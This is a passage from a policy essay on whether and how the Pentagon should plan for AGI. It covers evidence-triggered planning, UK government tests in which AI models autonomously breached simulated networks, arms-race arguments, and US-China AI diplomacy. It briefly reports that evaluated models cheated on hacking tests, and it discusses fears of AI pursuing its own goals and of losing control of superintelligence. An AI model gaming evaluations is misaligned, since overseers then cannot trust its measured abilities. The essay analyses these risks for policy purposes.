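Plummer's conditions and Narayanan and Kapoor's readiness to change course both point toward evidence-triggered planning, which ties costly preparation to observed signs, such as test results, instead of forecast dates. Neither Plummer nor the other two work out the details. To be of any use, a trigger needs four parts:

- a measure, such as how often AI models take over a realistic test network without help;
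- a threshold, such as success in half of all attempts;
- an owner, meaning a named official who must act when a model crosses the threshold;
- a prepared response, with the money and legal authority already in place.

A trigger is useful only if someone is responsible for acting on it and a response is planned. The Pentagon is weak on both. Kane and Chaudhry point out that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 called for reliable and controllable AI but named no office to assure it and provided no money.

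Measuring ability is also difficult. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. It also found that letting a model use more computing power raises its measured ability. The threshold therefore has to specify how much computing power the model gets, and somebody has to read the records of what it did. A planner can reduce the cost of false alarms by setting several thresholds, with a cheap response to the first and expensive responses only to later ones.

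### Whether the warning would come in time

The main objection to waiting is arithmetical. Suppose that some sign appears before a danger does. Waiting for the sign is safe only if

warning time ≥ detection delay + preparation time.

The warning time runs from the first sign of the danger to the danger itself. The detection delay is how long officials take to notice and believe the sign, and the preparation time is how long they then need to get ready.

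In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had succeeded in every completed run.

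The December report that the harder network had been breached came 238 days after Mythos Preview was announced on April 7. Section 1535 gives the Pentagon 409 days, from December 18, 2025 to January 31, 2027, to write its report. If officials had responded to the April result by starting a study of that length the same day, they would still have had 171 days left when the December report came out. The gap between the two abilities was even shorter, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September, so anyone who waited for the December report learned of its ability at least two months late.

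The comparison shows that one militarily useful ability can go from modest to formidable in less time than Congress allowed for a study. The 409 days is a deadline for a report, so it doesn't show how long the Pentagon would need to respond to an emergency. The comparison also doesn't show that AGI is near. A simulated network is a narrow test, and "hardest" means only the hardest the institute had built so far. The developers' safeguards were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A well-defended military network might have held. The military might also get much more warning of AI that could direct a campaign, because such AI would first have to succeed in exercises.

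Even with those limits, the tests count against relying on a gradual warning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while its successors succeeded every time, so among the models tested, a threshold of 50% would have given no more notice than one of 100%. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

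The institute's earlier forecasts had been wrong in the same direction. It tracks the length of hacking task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February the estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that pace too. Over 409 days, task length would grow about threefold at the first rate and sevenfold at the second. When The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* covered the latest models, it was still unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. Officials who rely on a trigger therefore don't have to guess when AGI will arrive, but they still have to guess how much time they will have after the trigger is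 met.

They can do more about the preparation time. Suppose the Pentagon already had a plan for protecting its networks that took 90 days to carry out. Even if officials needed a month to accept the April result, they would finish in about 120 days, well within the 238 days. Some work can't be shortened this way. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a security clearance for one engineer takes most of a year, and approving a system for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, so this work has to begin before the evidence arrives. Waiting for evidence before spending heavily therefore makes sense only if someone has already done the inexpensive planning, which is most of what Section 1535 calls for.

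### Risks that are not yet immediate

The AI Futures Project argues that even people who expect AI to advance slowly should start preparing now, whether transformative AI is 25, 50 or even 200 years away. It notes that people now wish earlier generations had built more houses, prescribed fewer antibiotics and borrowed less. The project accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and that early efforts against them are less likely to work. It concludes only that some basic steps would still be worth taking.

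The project also cites the debate over COVID-19 in March 2020. Some people saw that cases were growing exponentially and expected a pandemic, while others thought this too speculative because the world rarely changes that fast. The project concludes that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were safe. It acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

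This argument supports starting early but gives little guidance on what to do. With housing and antibiotics, the right policy was fairly clear decades ago. The Pentomic Army also prepared early, but for a war that never came, and was worse off for it. The no-regret measures avoid this problem, and the two camps largely agree on them. Both want early action on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies".

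They find it harder to agree on irreversible steps. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favor letting developers release powerful models for anyone to download, which would help defenders, but admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would rely on governments to change course if the evidence changed, but no government can recall a model once people have copied it. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

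## The argument that planning for AGI feeds an arms race

Preparing early has a risk of its own, which is that a rival may notice the preparations and respond to them.

### From planning to racing

Skeptics fear an arms race that begins when officials in one country believe that the first state to build AGI will gain a lasting lead. Those officials spend more to get there first and drop safeguards that would slow them down. Officials in a rival country see the spending but can't see the intentions behind it, so they assume the worst and do the same. That convinces the first country's officials that they were right to hurry. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, and the response leaves both less secure.

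AI is especially prone to this, Sarah Kreps explains in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organization RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. A government has much more trouble measuring a rival's progress in AI than counting its missiles, because that progress consists of code, data and work on private computer clusters.

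Competition already puts pressure on AI companies to relax their safeguards. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each let the company relax its safeguards if others did so. Outside testers were getting a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed a release for many months. This is good evidence that competition makes companies less cautious, but the competition was commercial and did not depend on defense ministries planning for AGI.

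### A competition with no finish line

In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, a Lawfare essay, Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute the belief that starts the sequence. The race to the Moon ended when astronauts planted a flag, but AI has no such endpoint. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think officials should say so publicly if that is what they mean by "winning".

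They also argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rival. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked and where to put their effort. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the same approach and released R1. Companies can also copy a rival's models more directly. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train their own models on them.

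Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. Countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because both depend on factories and on skills that nobody can download. Even a four-month lead may be worth having, given how quickly AI's hacking ability grew in the British tests. It could decide the outcome of a crisis, though not the course of the rest of the century.

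The usual argument for a permanent lead is that AI will start to improve itself, so a small advantage will keep growing. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because returns in technology normally diminish and the leader would still need chips and electricity. They may be right, but Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project on the same question, and nobody has settled it.

Belief in a race can also create one. Arbel and Tokson call this belief a "hyperstition", an idea that becomes real because people act on it. Each country takes the other's investment as further evidence that the race is on. This part of their argument bears most directly on defense planning, because a rival might also take a plan as evidence.

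But Arbel and Tokson's essay is about racing. It criticizes the White House's AI Action Plan and the Pentagon's hurry to adopt AI, and does not discuss Section 1535. They also accept that superintelligence could give a state enormous advantages, which fits poorly with their claim that the gains from leading are small and temporary. They answer that building it before anyone can make it reliably safe would be "collective suicide with extra steps". That is a strong reason not to race, but also a reason for a defense ministry to study superintelligence, especially since Arbel and Tokson want shared safety standards, a measured pace of development and international agreements on military AI, which officials who have never thought about the subject would negotiate badly.

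### Did the warnings backfire?

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that the people who warned of imminent AGI wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. He says their warnings gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He cites Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Marcus argues that years of hype had made the government want the technology so much that it tried to take it by force.

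Marcus offers this as a likely explanation ("perhaps in part because of the hype") and has no direct evidence of what motivated Hegseth. A simpler explanation is that a month before the dispute came to a head, Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. That order would have set him against Anthropic whatever he thought about AGI. Marcus also says that even 10 or 20 years would not be a long time to make AI safe, and he worries that people will ignore the warnings when real AGI does arrive.

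In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations now use a supposed race with China, along with speculative talk of extinction, to justify putting AI into military systems that would fail to meet older limits on risk. They point out that American engineers developed those formal limits during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life.

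The history Khlaaf and West describe complicates the arms-race objection. Engineers set strict limits in the middle of the Cold War, which suggests that a race makes it tempting to lower standards but doesn't force anyone to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws a comparison with the first atomic test. Some scientists feared beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. The paper warns that officials racing for superintelligence might accept a chance above 10% of losing control of the AI if the alternative was falling behind. Khlaaf and West would probably call that danger speculative, but both papers support having a defense ministry set a limit in advance and keep to it under pressure, and setting such a limit is a form of planning.

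### What drives the Pentagon's race

Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy on January 9, 2026, 22 days after the defense act became law. It appears to confirm the critics' fears. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He referred to an "AI arms race", told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and set up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute.

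The race he described, however, is to use AI that companies already sell. Under the Department of War strategy, the Pentagon is to give its three million military and civilian staff access to leading models and deploy each new model within 30 days of its public release. It will judge progress by measures such as how fast it deploys the systems and how much people use them. The public text does not mention AGI, superintelligence or the committee that Congress had just created. A classified annex might, so the public text doesn't rule out a secret AGI program. But the rush to adopt AI began well before Section 1535. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts this as the department's third such strategy in four years.

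The Pentagon is accepting more risk for the sake of speed, as Arbel and Tokson complain, but planning for AGI does not appear to be the cause. This also counts against the view that concentrating on present AI would calm the rivalry, since governments can race to adopt a technology as well as to invent one.

Beliefs about AGI had more influence under President Biden. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, important officials grew more concerned after ChatGPT's release that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would dominate. Restricting China's access to advanced chips became the center of their policy. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that the restrictions spurred China to develop its own technology and intensified the rivalry. This is the best historical support for the arms-race objection, but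 it is incomplete. Biden's first broad controls came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and worry about AGI was only one of the reasons for them. Chip controls are also very different from a study or a wargame.

The Trump administration still describes AI as a race, though several of its officials reject the idea that AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which says at the outset that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant remarked that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is thin evidence, but since the plan didn't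 mention AGI, it suggests that the talk of dominance was the provocation.

### What China is trying to do

American planners may be about to provoke an arms race with China, unless China is already racing to build AGI, in which case they can hardly be blamed for starting one. The evidence on whether China is racing doesn't support a simple yes or no.

China's clearest national commitment is to using AI widely. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reports a goal of integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. The government's main plan for doing so, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Beijing also has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies competing to make AI cheaper, more widely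 used and better integrated into cars, phones and robots. It names the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions who talk about AGI.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the opposite case, arguing that Chinese leaders treat advanced research and widespread use as two halves of one policy. Its evidence is strongest at the local level. Beijing's city government backed a new institute for general AI in 2020 and published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" in 2023, and Shanghai started its own program in 2025. At the national level, the case relies more on interpretation, such as counting the AI+ plan's support for AI agents and large general models as support for AGI. *Wuhan’s AI Development*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, also states that China's national government shares the goal of building AGI.

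National evidence has been firmer since March 2026, but there is still little of it. China's new Five-Year Plan promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to a post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, but the Jamestown Foundation quotes a similar phrase from a 2017 national plan. The translation is also uncertain, because the Chinese term can equally mean "general-purpose AI", which is much less suggestive of a superweapon.

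This suggests that China is pursuing both, with far more weight on widespread use. That may reflect its constraints as much as its preferences. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones, so their priorities could change if either constraint eased. Opinion is already changing. On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

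China's intentions matter less than they seem to because knowledge about AI spreads easily. If Chinese companies can copy an American breakthrough within months, China could have AGI soon after the United States without racing for it. And if American officials have misread China's aims, they need better intelligence analysis to find out, which is part of what Section 1535 calls for.

### Planning that a rival can live with

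Studying AGI is different from racing to build it, and planning can cover accidents, early warning and talks as well as weapons. But this distinction reassures a rival only if the rival can see it. A Chinese analyst who learns that the Pentagon has a "Super Intelligence Office" might reasonably suspect a project to build superintelligence, even though the office's renaming marked no technical milestone.

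Contributors to the RAND and Perry World House collection disagree about whether fast progress toward AGI is dangerous. Kreps, who thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, considers the long, uncertain period before it the most dangerous, because states will misjudge each other. She would rather see fast progress that outsiders can observe, and she warns against a situation in which everyone expects transformative AI and "no one wants to plan for it openly". Brundage thinks fast progress is itself the danger. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He wants common safety standards, with inspectors tracking the supply of AI chips to help catch cheating. Kreps's proposal has the bigger weakness, because countries in a race have strong reasons to hide their progress. Both want governments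 to prepare together and openly. Brundage points out that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them into it.

Others in the collection ask whether AGI would overturn the balance of power. James Fearon argues that it would not let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep its systems off networks. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of a disarming strike could still start a war. If Fearon is right, a careful public study that persuaded both governments would make them safer. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for instance by using distinct hardware,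 so that a new data center would cause less alarm.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on threats of sabotage instead. They oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because satellites could easily spot the site and China would not wait quietly for the result. They expect states to deter any such bid by threatening cyberattacks first and, in the extreme, strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. To keep this deterrence stable, governments would agree on steps of escalation, build data centers away from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

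Planning to attack a rival's AGI project is the most provocative kind of contingency planning. A state must decide when the project has become dangerous enough to attack, which is hard when AGI has no visible threshold, and a mistaken strike could start the war it was meant to prevent. Preparing to sabotage China's data centers would also look to China like preparing to attack. A crisis hotline or a plan for containing an AI accident carries far less of that risk.

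Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, uses game theory to explain why talks might work. Washington behaves as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does. Graylin prefers to model the rivalry as a stag hunt. Two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag that feeds both for a month, a hunter who goes after a hare eats for a week, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. If a month is four weeks, cooperating yields more food on average whenever the chance that the other hunter will cooperate is above one in four. In a military rivalry, trusting wrongly could be much worse than missing a meal, so a government would want to be considerably more certain that the other side will cooperate. Still, reliable information about the other side can change the best choice in a stag hunt, but not in a single round of the prisoner's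 dilemma.

Talks have made some progress. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's record of the meeting adds little detail, and "involved" could mean almost anything. Someone has to work out what it means for a missile battery or a drone swarm, and that work overlaps with the committee's task of designing ways for people to override AI.

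### Critics at odds with each other

Critics of an AGI race disagree about defense policy. Horowitz and Kahn agree with Arbel and Tokson that there is no finish line, but they want the United States to win a long competition by adopting AI better than China does. Arbel and Tokson see pressure to adopt military AI quickly as part of the danger, because commanders will hand over too much to machines. They point to the war in Ukraine, where both sides have used drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

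These skeptics also disagree about superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson list human extinction among the possible consequences of racing, while Khlaaf and West argue that such talk has helped weaken safety standards. They can hold these views without opposing a study. Horowitz, for example, helped edit the RAND and Perry World House collection on AGI in the same month that he and Kahn published their essay against racing for it.
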